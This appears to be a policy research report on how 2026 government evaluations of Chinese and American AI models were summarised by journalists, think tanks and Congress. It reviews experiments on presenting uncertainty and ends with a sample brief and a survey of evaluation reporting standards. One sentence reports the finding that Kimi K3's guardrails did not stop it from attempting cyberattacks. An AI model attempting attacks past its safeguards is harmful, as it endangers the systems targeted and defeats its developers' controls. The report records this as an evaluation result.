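CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. The key findings, in plain text at the top, gave the lag of about eight months, the five domains, and a competing estimate of about two months based on DeepSeek's own data. The 95% confidence intervals for the models' ability scores were in a chart and a table. CAISI printed no interval for the lag itself, so a reporter who wanted a margin of error for the eight months would have had to calculate one.

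Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) gave the lag and its source in the headline but left out the intervals and the two-month figure. It named only three of the five domains, mathematics, software engineering and natural sciences, and described them as the ones where DeepSeek did best. It omitted hacking and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 and 33 percentage points. Software engineering was hardly a strength either, since the gap on PortBench was 34 points. Someone reading only this article would learn that DeepSeek was behind overall but not that hacking was one of its weakest areas, which is probably what a security official would most want to know.

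The same Digital Watch article did keep one range, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek cost between 53% less and 41% more than a comparable American model, depending on the benchmark. CAISI had put that range in a sentence, but the capability intervals were in a chart and a table. This suggests that a range is more likely to reach the public if a reporter can copy it from the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-month figure was also in the text but wasn't repeated.

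Some secondhand reports keep details of the evaluation. Hong, a reporter for the South Korean site Digital Today, worked from an account by another news site, Gigazine, and still mentioned that CAISI had used nine benchmarks in five areas. But by July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the eight-month figure as the US government's assessment without mentioning the domains, the margin or any rival estimate.

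Some policy commentary came out before CAISI had published anything. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations responded to the model's release. Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt both put the American lead at about seven months, without giving a range or naming a source. Michael Horowitz gave no number and argued that the more important contest was over which country's models people adopt.

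McGuire also quoted DeepSeek's technical paper, which put the company's model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading ones. Someone who read only CAISI's page could easily conclude that DeepSeek had claimed to be two months behind, but that figure was CAISI's interpretation of the scores DeepSeek had chosen to publish. DeepSeek's own estimate differed from CAISI's by two to five months, not six.

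| Account | Lag | Domains | 95% intervals | Developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | About 8 months | All five | For ability scores only | About 2 months, inferred from DeepSeek's data |
| Digital Watch | About 8 months | Three of five | None | None |
| Axios, July | About 8 months | None | None | None |
| Council on Foreign Relations, April | About 7 months, from other estimates | Reasoning and agent tasks | None | 3 to 6 months, in DeepSeek's words |

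McGuire's part of the article ran under a heading stating that American export controls "are working". A seven-month lead can't prove that, because nobody knows how large the lead would have been without the controls.

### Kimi K3 and the lead that disappeared

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the first evidence of its performance came from Arena. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that voters preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). It was also ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking. The article warned that the model had been available for only a few hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it did real work.

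The next day's Axios article opened by saying that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. It used the same Arena results but didn't repeat the warning. Further down, it said only that the American cushion "may have collapsed".

A reader could fairly infer from the Arena results that voters liked Kimi K3's web pages at least as much as those of its American rivals. The results did not measure its ability in hacking or science, or whether it could work unsupervised. The score of 1,679 was also new, and the newsletter article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* called it "preliminary" and noted that Kimi K3 came first in six of seven front-end categories.

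Axios compared the July Arena results with CAISI's spring estimate of an eight-month gap to show how fast the gap had closed. But CAISI had tested a different model on nine benchmarks, none of which used votes, so the change of test could account for much of the difference. If Arena had ranked DeepSeek V4 in April, comparing that rank with Kimi K3's in July would have shown whether Chinese models had gained with voters.

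The article also mentioned estimates that China was six to 12 months behind the American frontier. A day later, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributed that range to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had applied it in May to the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If both articles meant the same estimate, the first had broadened a claim about cyber capabilities to AI in general. Votes on web pages couldn't refute the claim about cyber capabilities.

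Another claim became stronger as others repeated it. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in *China has caught up in frontier AI* that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Shen opened *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* by stating that Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap to "a matter of weeks", without "something approaching". In the line under the headline, analysts said the model could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'", which a reader could take as a forecast. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, a Belgian business group, then summarized the South China Morning Post's coverage in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Its headline put the gap at a "couple of weeks", although the article quoted Fedasiuk in full.

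Fedasiuk's own phrase, "a matter of weeks", has some support. Matching Kimi K3 to its neighbors on the Artificial Analysis index gives a lag of weeks, but trend lines and Epoch AI's index both give months. A reader couldn't tell from the phrase that its support comes from one index and one way of measuring.

Other writers estimated a longer lag from the same release. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months, down from a "debated 6-9 months". In *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess, and said the error bars were larger than usual because few people had been able to try the model. These are personal judgments, not calculations, but Mowshowitz tells readers how uncertain the estimate is and why. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026)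 described the lag as "just a few months", which is vague enough to fit nearly all of these estimates.

### The joint assessment a week later

On 23 July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results on Kimi K3's hacking ability. They called the results "preliminary" in the title and warned that Kimi K3's overall score had a wider interval. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) specified cyberattack ability in its headline but gave the ExploitBench scores without intervals.

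That omission did little harm. With 41 tasks, the standard error of the gap is at most about ten points if the tasks are independent, so a 44-point gap is more than four standard errors. But the article went too far in presenting the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models in general. Businesses may switch to a Chinese model because it writes good code cheaply, and the hacking tests had no bearing on that.

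The Decoder explained the scale of the institutes' chart but got it slightly wrong. It wrote in a caption that a 400-point rise means a tenfold increase in the *probability* of solving a task, whereas the institutes had written *odds*. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 50% chance of success to 91%, while multiplying the probability by ten would give an impossible 500%. The mistake makes a gap on the chart look larger than it is, and few readers would be likely to notice it.

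The article also said that Kimi K3's results fitted an earlier estimate of four to seven months from AISI, the British institute. AISI based that estimate on older models, so it provides reasonable context but doesn't measure Kimi K3.

A week later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire told the think tank's president that the joint assessment "concludes" that Kimi K3 was probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The assessment's text gives no lag in months. Readers can estimate one from its trend chart, but the estimate would be their own and would carry the wide interval that the institutes warned about. NIST updated the page on 12 August, so the version McGuire read in July may have been worded differently.

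McGuire specified in that sentence that the result was about hacking, but then concluded that China was staying "around 6–8 months behind the United States" in AI as a whole. The hacking result alone can't support this broader claim.

The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, made an equally broad claim, maintaining that the United States still led the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article from 27 July. The joint assessment is good evidence of an American lead in hacking, but it can't establish a lead in the whole race. It also can't contradict an Arena ranking of web pages, because a model can come first in that ranking and far behind in hacking, as Kimi K3 did.

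Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a similar leap in 2025, when the press release on NIST's website about CAISI's evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models quoted him as saying that "American AI dominates". The same release described CAISI as part of NIST's effort to advance American leadership in AI. That stated purpose gives readers a reason to check the tables rather than rely on the quotation, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

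### What members of Congress took from it

Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. Cotton (2026) claimed American leadership only in the most advanced closed models, which is more precise than the Commerce Department's version. His claim in the same sentence that Chinese progress "highlights alarming gaps" is much harder to check, because he names no ability, test or number of months.

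Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, used the joint assessment in August when he asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had no permanent director and why, according to press reports, officials had blocked some of its assessments. The summary published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) kept the word "preliminary" and cited the finding that Kimi K3's guardrails had not stopped it from attempting attacks. That finding doesn't depend on the model's rank, because even a last-place model with no working safeguards could be a concern.

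The letter's footnotes are a rare record of what a congressional office reads. Khanna (2026) cited the institutes' own page, the South China Morning Post, CNN, CNBC, the Financial Times and the Interconnects newsletter. The office therefore had both the primary results and press accounts of them. If a newspaper had left out the domain or the margin, the office could have checked the original, but the footnotes don't show whether anyone did.

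The House chairmen's report of November 2026 needed less precise evidence. It refers to "near-frontier performance", which could mean a lag of two months or eight. The report uses the phrase to help explain why Chinese models are spreading, and the vagueness is harmless there because a company will adopt a cheap model that is good enough for its work, whatever the exact lag. The phrase would be too vague to support a claim about whether export controls had failed.

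### Why the qualifications drop out

Some qualifiers are lost because headlines have to be short. A confidence interval is awkward in a headline, and even "about" can be cut. Digital Watch's headline gave a lag of "eight months", and the line below it included "about".

Even a short report has room to name the domain tested. The South China Morning Post did so in three words, "in cyberattack ability". UK AISI (2026) summarized the Kimi K3 assessment on its website in one 18-word sentence that named both the domain and the American closed models it had used for comparison.

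Headlines also went further than the articles under them. The Washington Examiner reported in a headline that China was blowing past America, but wrote in the opening paragraph that China was "closing the gap quickly", which would mean it was still behind. Editors often write the headlines, so the mismatch doesn't show that the writer misread the evidence. It still matters because many people see only the headline.

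Deadlines only weakly explain why journalists leave out warnings about early results. Axios included a warning about early benchmarks within hours of Kimi K3's release but left it out the next day, when there had been more time to think. Deadlines more clearly affect what evidence writers have. The Arena ranking was available on the first day, while the government results took a week. Similarly, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations had DeepSeek's own paper in April but not CAISI's evaluation.

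Reporters can't quote an evaluation's caveats until the government publishes the results, which can take months. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

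Politics affects how people use the results, but that doesn't show that it makes them drop caveats. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the release by calling for "permissionless innovation". Axios noted that Sacks had championed the same policy for years, so the ranking can't have led him to it. Others used the same release to argue for tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, though a ranking of web pages isn't evidence for either policy.

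A writer's omissions don't establish a motive. McGuire recommended cutting China off from American computing power in April, citing a seven-month lead as evidence that the controls were working, and again in July, citing a lead of six to eight months as evidence that China was exploiting every loophole. McGuire may have settled on the recommendation before considering the numbers, but also had a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the lead, because Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips. In April, McGuire also quoted DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months, which made the American lead look smaller than the seven months in the same article.

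## How should a comparison be worded and drawn for a non-technical reader?

Digital Watch's article suggested that a range is more likely to be kept when it is written in a sentence than when it is drawn in a chart, but one article is weak evidence. Researchers in other fields have tested how wording and charts affect thousands of readers, mostly in experiments on official statistics, climate science and intelligence reports. The results support fairly clear advice on numbers and words, and less certain advice on charts.

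### A range costs less trust than a vague caveat

Officials often worry that readers will trust a number less once they learn it is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group saw only the estimate, a second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat.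 The drop of 0.21 with the range was small enough to be chance, but the verbal caveat lowered trust by a full point.

The team then pooled the four online experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the number (0.03), and a verbal caveat lowered it a little (0.21).

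The BBC experiment tested versions of a real news article on 1,531 of its readers. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another gave it as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of the second version thought the figure slightly less certain, but they showed no measurable loss of trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

In the third experiment, readers who saw the number described only as "estimated" were as sure of it as readers who saw no caveat. Giving a full range after the best estimate made readers less sure without a measurable loss of trust. Writing the same range as "±99,000" lowered trust in the number by about half a point. The ± sign did not lower trust in the fourth experiment, which was about migration, so the main reason to write out the range is that it is easier to read. In that experiment, people who disliked immigration reacted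 to the caveats in much the same way as people who welcomed it.

The width of the range had little effect. In the second experiment, readers who saw a range half as wide as the original rated the number about as uncertain as readers who saw one twice as wide. Without context, most people can't tell whether a margin is large. A writer who prints "75% (71% to 79%)" beside "74% (68% to 79%)" therefore has to add that the difference is too small to show which model is better.

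In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people behind the number. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found no loss of trust from a range even when the number was a forecast of deaths. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication, but the samples are large and the results agree.

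### Probability words need numbers beside them

The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the words it uses for probability. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" means above 66%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probability the IPCC's authors had in mind in 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from its report.

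A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Letting some volunteers open the panel's table of definitions with a click helped only slightly. Showing others the numbers next to the word in every sentence worked better. With the numbers in the text, 41% of answers fell outside the official definition, compared with 53% without them.

A later survey found the same misreading beyond one American campus. Budescu (2016) told the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the survey had 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses, and that every sample read the panel's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Putting the numbers beside the words helped in every language.

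A separate team, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), found a larger benefit in *Verbal probabilities*, where 924 people, mostly Australians, read sentences from American intelligence reports. Each person gave the lowest and highest probability that the writer might have meant. On average, this range overlapped with the official one by 32% when the sentence used words alone and by 66% when it included the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up box both did little. According to Wintle and colleagues, participants in the international climate survey had opened the table only one time in eight. A glossary at the back of an evaluation report would probably not help much either.

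Part of the trouble is that official scales don't match how people ordinarily use probability words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from ordinary usage, and readers understood these better than the official ones. For the climate terms, readers' estimates agreed with the new scale about 40% of the time and with the climate panel's scale 26% of the time. Because 40% is still low, even well-chosen definitions need to be printed.

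Official bodies also disagree about what the words mean. In the scales compared in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" runs from 60% to 90% for NATO and from 66% to 100% for the climate panel. "Very unlikely" is 5% to 20% in American intelligence reports but below 10% in climate reports. A 62% chance would be "likely" for NATO and "about as likely as not" for the climate panel. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research consistently criticizes using such words alone. If CAISI wants to keep "probably" in its summaries, it could add a range in brackets each time.

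### Charts can make a lead look too decisive

An error bar usually shows how precisely testers know an average. Readers may mistake it for the spread of individual results, which is usually much wider. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) measured the effects of this confusion in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*.

In one experiment, participants imagined a contest in which two players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Each participant could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time. One group saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals around the two averages, which were narrow because they came from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Another group saw intervals that covered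 95% of individual slides, and these overlapped almost completely.

Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those shown narrow intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those shown wide ones put it at 67%. The first group offered 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder and the second offered 50, though it was worth only 17.5 to someone who cared about average winnings. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption helped a little, narrowing the gap between the offers from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars.

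A second experiment, with 1,830 people, compared a weak advantage with a strong one, where the special boulder would win 76% of the time. People who saw confidence intervals raised their estimates by only three points between the two cases, because most had already guessed high. People who saw individual slides, as wide intervals or as an animation, raised their estimates by ten points.

Even experts can misread a chart that shows only how precisely an average has been estimated. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw such charts overestimated the effect of a treatment. Those who saw charts that also showed how much individual outcomes varied judged the effect more accurately.

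Claude Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 87.1% to 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the public test of software repairs. The error bars are far apart, but they don't show how often Opus beat GLM on individual problems, and a reader could easily conclude that it did so nearly every time. CAISI's standard errors are consistent with a test of 489 problems, each either passed or failed. If CAISI scored them that way, the two models had the same result on at least 62% of the problems, and a writer could say that "Opus succeeded where GLM failed on at most one problem in four." That sentence gives a buyer a better sense of the lead than an error bar does.

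The shape of the error bar also misleads readers. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher that found two biases. When an error bar sits on top of a solid column, people think values inside the column are more likely than values above it. They also treat every value inside the error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. Readers did better with a *gradient plot*, in which a solid band covers the 95% interval and fades out beyond it.

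Arawjo proposes a fading band for AI scores that is faint at the edge of the 99% interval and almost invisible at the edge of the 99.9% interval. This is a sensible way to avoid implying a sharp cutoff, but Correll and Gleicher calculated the fading differently, so their results support the idea more than Arawjo's exact design.

The mark for the average can also distract readers. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty chart, each with and without the average marked. They warn that when a design emphasizes averages, people may overlook the uncertainty and judge an effect by the distance between two marks. This is a reason to draw the uncertainty band boldly and the average as a small tick. The text can still give the best estimate with a range, a format that van der Bles and colleagues found worked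 well in text.

### Which findings carry over to AI scores

The advice on wording should carry over best to AI. People misread "very likely" in sentences about Afghanistan and about heat waves, in 17 languages, and there is no reason to expect them to read it more accurately in sentences about AI. Adding numerical ranges in brackets helped in both fields.

The finding that ranges reduce trust only slightly probably carries over to a single score, which a newspaper would report in the same way as an unemployment rate. This is less certain for a comparison, because readers of a model ranking want to know which model is better and may find a range more frustrating. Trust in a statistics office may also be harder to lose than trust in a company that tests its own product. The loss of trust isn't always negligible. Kerr and colleagues mention another pandemic study in which people who saw a range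 instead of a single forecast of deaths expressed less trust in scientists.

These experiments are also of little help with leaks and faulty answer keys, because they tested only *direct* uncertainty, which is about the number itself. Kerr and colleagues distinguish this from *indirect* uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the number. A warning that a model may have seen the questions is indirect and usually has no number attached, so it most resembles the verbal caveats that lowered trust. A loss of trust would be appropriate here, because the score is less reliable.

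The boulder experiments are the closest match to a model comparison because they involved a choice between two options, as a purchase does. But the participants were online workers playing an invented game, so the size of the error, 86% instead of 57%, may not be the same for a ministry choosing software.

None of these experiments recruited legislators or ministers. The nearest evidence comes from Ho and colleagues, who based their intelligence scale on the judgments of a small group of Canadian analysts and checked it with a group of British ones. Analysts write intelligence reports more often than they act on them. Policymakers probably misread charts and probability words about as much as other educated people do, since Zhang and colleagues' experts did, but they could well react differently to caveats.

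### One result in six formats

On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8 ± 5.4 and GLM-5.2 41.7 ± 4.5, where the margins are standard errors. The table presents this result in six ways. The chances in the fourth row assume that the scores are independent and that, before the test, a gap of any size was equally likely.

| Format | PortBench result | Likely mistake |
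|---|---|---|
| Point score | Opus 61%, DeepSeek 44%, GLM 42% | DeepSeek is better than GLM |
| Score with 95% range | Opus 53–69%, DeepSeek 33–54%, GLM 33–51% | Opus and DeepSeek are tied, because their ranges overlap |
| Ranking with ties | Opus first, DeepSeek and GLM joint second | The step from first to second could be any size |
| Chance that A beats B | Opus over DeepSeek 99%, DeepSeek over GLM 62% | DeepSeek does better on 62% of tasks |
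| Defined words | Opus is very likely (over 90%) better than DeepSeek; DeepSeek is about as likely as not (33–66%) to be better than GLM | Few, but the sentence is long |
| Shaded band | Solid from 53% to 69% for Opus, fading beyond | Readers may still compare overlaps |

Presenting the scores alone is the worst choice here because DeepSeek and GLM are almost equally likely to be the better model. GLM led by 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and trailed by 2.1 on PortBench. If both tests count equally, DeepSeek is ahead by 0.2 points, with a standard error of about four points.

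Ranges fix that problem, but whether they overlap is a poor test of whether two models are tied. The ranges for Opus and DeepSeek overlap between 53% and 54%, although the gap between the models is 2.5 times its standard error. Chatbot Arena's old rule for ties, which looks only at whether intervals overlap, would put DeepSeek level with Opus in first place and GLM second, even though the test can hardly separate DeepSeek from GLM. A publisher who wants to show ties should calculate the gap between each pair of models and the margin of error for that gap. Doing so here puts Opus alone in first place. As in league tables of schools or hospitals, ranks alone would still hide how far apart the scores are.

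Most readers want to know the chance that one model is better than another, but they can misread it. A 99% chance that Opus has the higher average doesn't mean that it does better on 99% of tasks. The figure also looks more exact than it is, because it depends on how correlated the models' results are. DeepSeek's chance of being better than GLM would be 66% instead of 62% if the correlation were 0.5. Words with defined probability ranges, such as "likely", are a reasonable way to avoid this false precision, and they can be used in a headline or a speech, where a chart can't.

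The clearest chart plots the gaps between scores instead of the scores themselves. Opus leads DeepSeek by 17 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 30. DeepSeek leads GLM by 2 points, with an interval from −12 to 16. If the chart has a line at zero, readers only have to see whether a band crosses it, rather than judge how much two ranges overlap. The text can then give each score with its range and state which models the test distinguishes.

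CAISI's wording shows why that last step is useful. Its assessment called GLM-5.2 "probably the strongest open-weight model for 'coding'" and defined coding to include hacking. A buyer who wants to maintain ordinary software could take that as a reason to prefer GLM to DeepSeek, but the two software tests alone don't support that preference.

### Likelihood and confidence are different

A claim can be very likely on the available evidence even when that evidence is thin. Intelligence agencies and medical panels therefore judge how likely a claim is separately from how good the evidence for it is. The quality of the evidence depends on factors such as the number of independent sources and the assumptions behind the analysis. Medical panels that use a system called GRADE, for example, rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately from the size of a treatment's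 effect.

Writers can confuse readers by combining a likelihood with a confidence level. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report that calls an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence" in brackets. Many readers would think these mean the same thing. The American intelligence standard, ICD 203, tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The phrase "95% confidence interval" adds to the confusion because it describes chance error, not the quality of a test. In a brief for officials, "range" is a better word for the interval.

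The distinction between probability and confidence suits model comparisons. If someone found faulty checks in PortBench, the standard errors would stay the same, so the calculated chance that Opus leads would still be 99%. But confidence in the result would fall, and a careful writer would say so in a separate sentence.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend pairing a probability with a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is (strong, moderate or weak). They also describe widening the probability to a range, such as "between 25% and 50%" instead of 40%. This is shorter, but it mixes chance with ignorance, so an official can't tell whether more testing would help. They reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability. They propose a one-page "AI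 Risk Report Card", but note that researchers still need to test whether it helps.

### A sample brief

The following brief is for a ministry choosing a model for software work. It uses CAISI's July 2026 results, with standard errors converted to 95% ranges.

> **Which of three AI models is best at software work? (July 2026)**
>
> Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both software tests in a US government assessment. The results don't show which of the other two is better. On a public test of repairing existing programs, Opus 4.8 scored 87% (range 84% to 90%), GLM-5.2 scored 75% (71% to 79%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% (68% to 79%). On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 61% (53% to 69%), 42% (33% to 51%) and 44% (33% to 54%). Opus 4.8 is very likely (over 90%) to lead on new tasks of these two kinds. The ranges allow for chance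 but not for faults in the tests. The evidence for other software work is moderate. Models may have been exposed to answers to the public test, and some of its checks reject correct work. The private test should not have leaked, but outsiders can't inspect it. If quality matters most, Opus 4.8 is the model to try first. If you must run the model on your own servers, you can choose between the other two on cost, speed and security. A trial on about 100 of your own tasks could change this advice, as could a newer model or a price for Opus 4.8 that outweighs its lead.

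The brief gives the conclusion before the numbers and puts the ranges in sentences that a reporter can copy. It states outright that the tests can't separate GLM from DeepSeek, because most readers wouldn't work that out from two overlapping ranges. It says "very likely (over 90%)" instead of the calculated 99% because the calculation treats the test tasks as a random sample of similar work, and nobody has checked that they are.

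A buyer may conclude that Opus 4.8 is stronger at work like that in the tests. The buyer may also doubt the claim by Z.ai, GLM's developer, that GLM falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, since it trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 and 19 points. PortBench's score is the percentage of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes, so a score of 61% doesn't mean that Opus would rewrite 61% of programs correctly. A program that passes most of its checks may still be unusable.

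The buyer's own results could also differ from CAISI's because CAISI used a simple agent and a fixed budget. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such differences in setup. A ministry that plans to use a commercial coding product should run its trial with that product.

If two models have different results on 30% of tasks and the better one leads by 15 points, a trial of about 100 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting the lead. A trial of 20 tasks would probably miss it. The brief also needs its date in the title, because Anthropic and Z.ai have both released newer models since July.

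### Do caveats do more harm than good?

Vague caveats do lower trust, by about half a standard deviation in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. A publisher should still give a range, because readers will otherwise act on a lead that may not exist, and a range lowers trust only slightly. The publisher shouldn't expect the range to make it seem more honest, since Kerr and colleagues found no case in which admitting uncertainty raised trust.

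A publisher can reduce that loss of trust further by replacing vague caveats with specific ones. From "These results should be interpreted with caution", a reader learns only that something is wrong, while a count of the tasks with faulty checks shows how large the problem is. No experiment here tested that exact change for leaks or faulty checks, but it is consistent with the finding that a number reduced trust less than a general statement did. The experiments also measured trust right after people read the text, so they can't show what happens to a publisher's reputation when it announces a lead without a margin of error and the lead disappears in the next test.

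Readers' lack of time is a more serious difficulty. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on work at the research organization RAND, Wei (2025) warned that a policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page summary, and advised evaluators to explain what a score means for a specific risk and what the reader can do about it. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result, but it fits the finding that people rarely open a table of definitions. The few sentences that readers will see therefore have to include everything they must know.

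That means leaving out most caveats. A useful test is whether a caveat would change the decision. The sample brief takes a little over a minute to read. It mentions the leak because a buyer might otherwise rely on the public score alone. It omits the token budgets, the type of chip and the way CAISI handled repeated attempts, which all belong in an appendix. If the reader has time for only one sentence, it should be "Opus 4.8 led on both software tests, and the other two were too close to separate."

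People can also use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Budescu and colleagues noted in 2009 that some critics of the climate panel invoked uncertainty to dismiss its findings altogether. An official who dislikes a purchase or a rule could use an error bar the same way, and no format will stop someone who has already decided. But a clear format makes the excuse easier to spot. An official who cites the range for Opus on PortBench as a reason to wait has to explain why a lead of 4 to 30 points over DeepSeek is not enough.

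Sometimes uncertainty is a reason to act now. If the true gap between GLM and DeepSeek on PortBench is the two points that CAISI measured, detecting it reliably without a paired comparison would take almost 90 times as many tasks. No ministry should wait for that, because a gap so small would matter less than price or security, which the ministry can compare today.

Delay makes sense when a cheap test could reverse an expensive decision. If the ministry is about to sign a five-year contract for Opus, a two-week trial is worth waiting for. The brief can name the trial and set a deadline, so that readers know what evidence is needed and when to expect it.

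## What reporting standards have been proposed, and does anyone have to follow them?

A ministry can write such a brief only if testers publish their margins of error, test conditions and known faults. Government bodies and researchers have drawn up several lists of what testers should disclose, nearly all voluntary. The laws in force in December 2026 contain much less about uncertainty than the voluntary lists.

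### The main proposals

Several other proposed standards build on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that CAISI released in January 2026. CAISI wrote it for technical staff at organizations that test AI, and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have followed. In November the center, which now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It covers tests of uplift, meaning how much a system improves a person's ability to do a task. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's new term for AI.

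In July, a group of ten members, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, issued guidance for outside testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* adds detail to the NIST draft on running a test. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is the group's first such document. Canada's industry department, ISED, contributed a disclosure list to a related series, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

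Researchers have proposed their own reporting formats. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should include about the auditor as well as the test. STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risk tests, with a three-page template. Developers who follow it should report statistical uncertainty as well as scores, but it doesn't cover comparisons of coding or reasoning scores. *Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 audit of public results, is also a reporting format with a website.

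| Proposal | Noise | Contamination | Choice of tests | Non-technical readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Caution about internet access | Record what each benchmark measures and why it fits | Written for technical staff |
| International Network | Power analysis when choosing a test | Keep questions or answers private | Record the purpose and changes to the setup | Interpretation out of scope |
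| ISED | Confidence intervals for almost all tests | Hold back much of the test | State the purpose and conflicts of interest | Fit the detail to the audience |
| Staufer and colleagues | Left to guidance on each kind of test | Left to guidance on each kind of test | Justify the scope, say who chose and paid the auditor | Executive summary |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Not among its four signals | Free text | Show which tests have results, and from whom | Plain-language view by default |

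### What they ask for on noise

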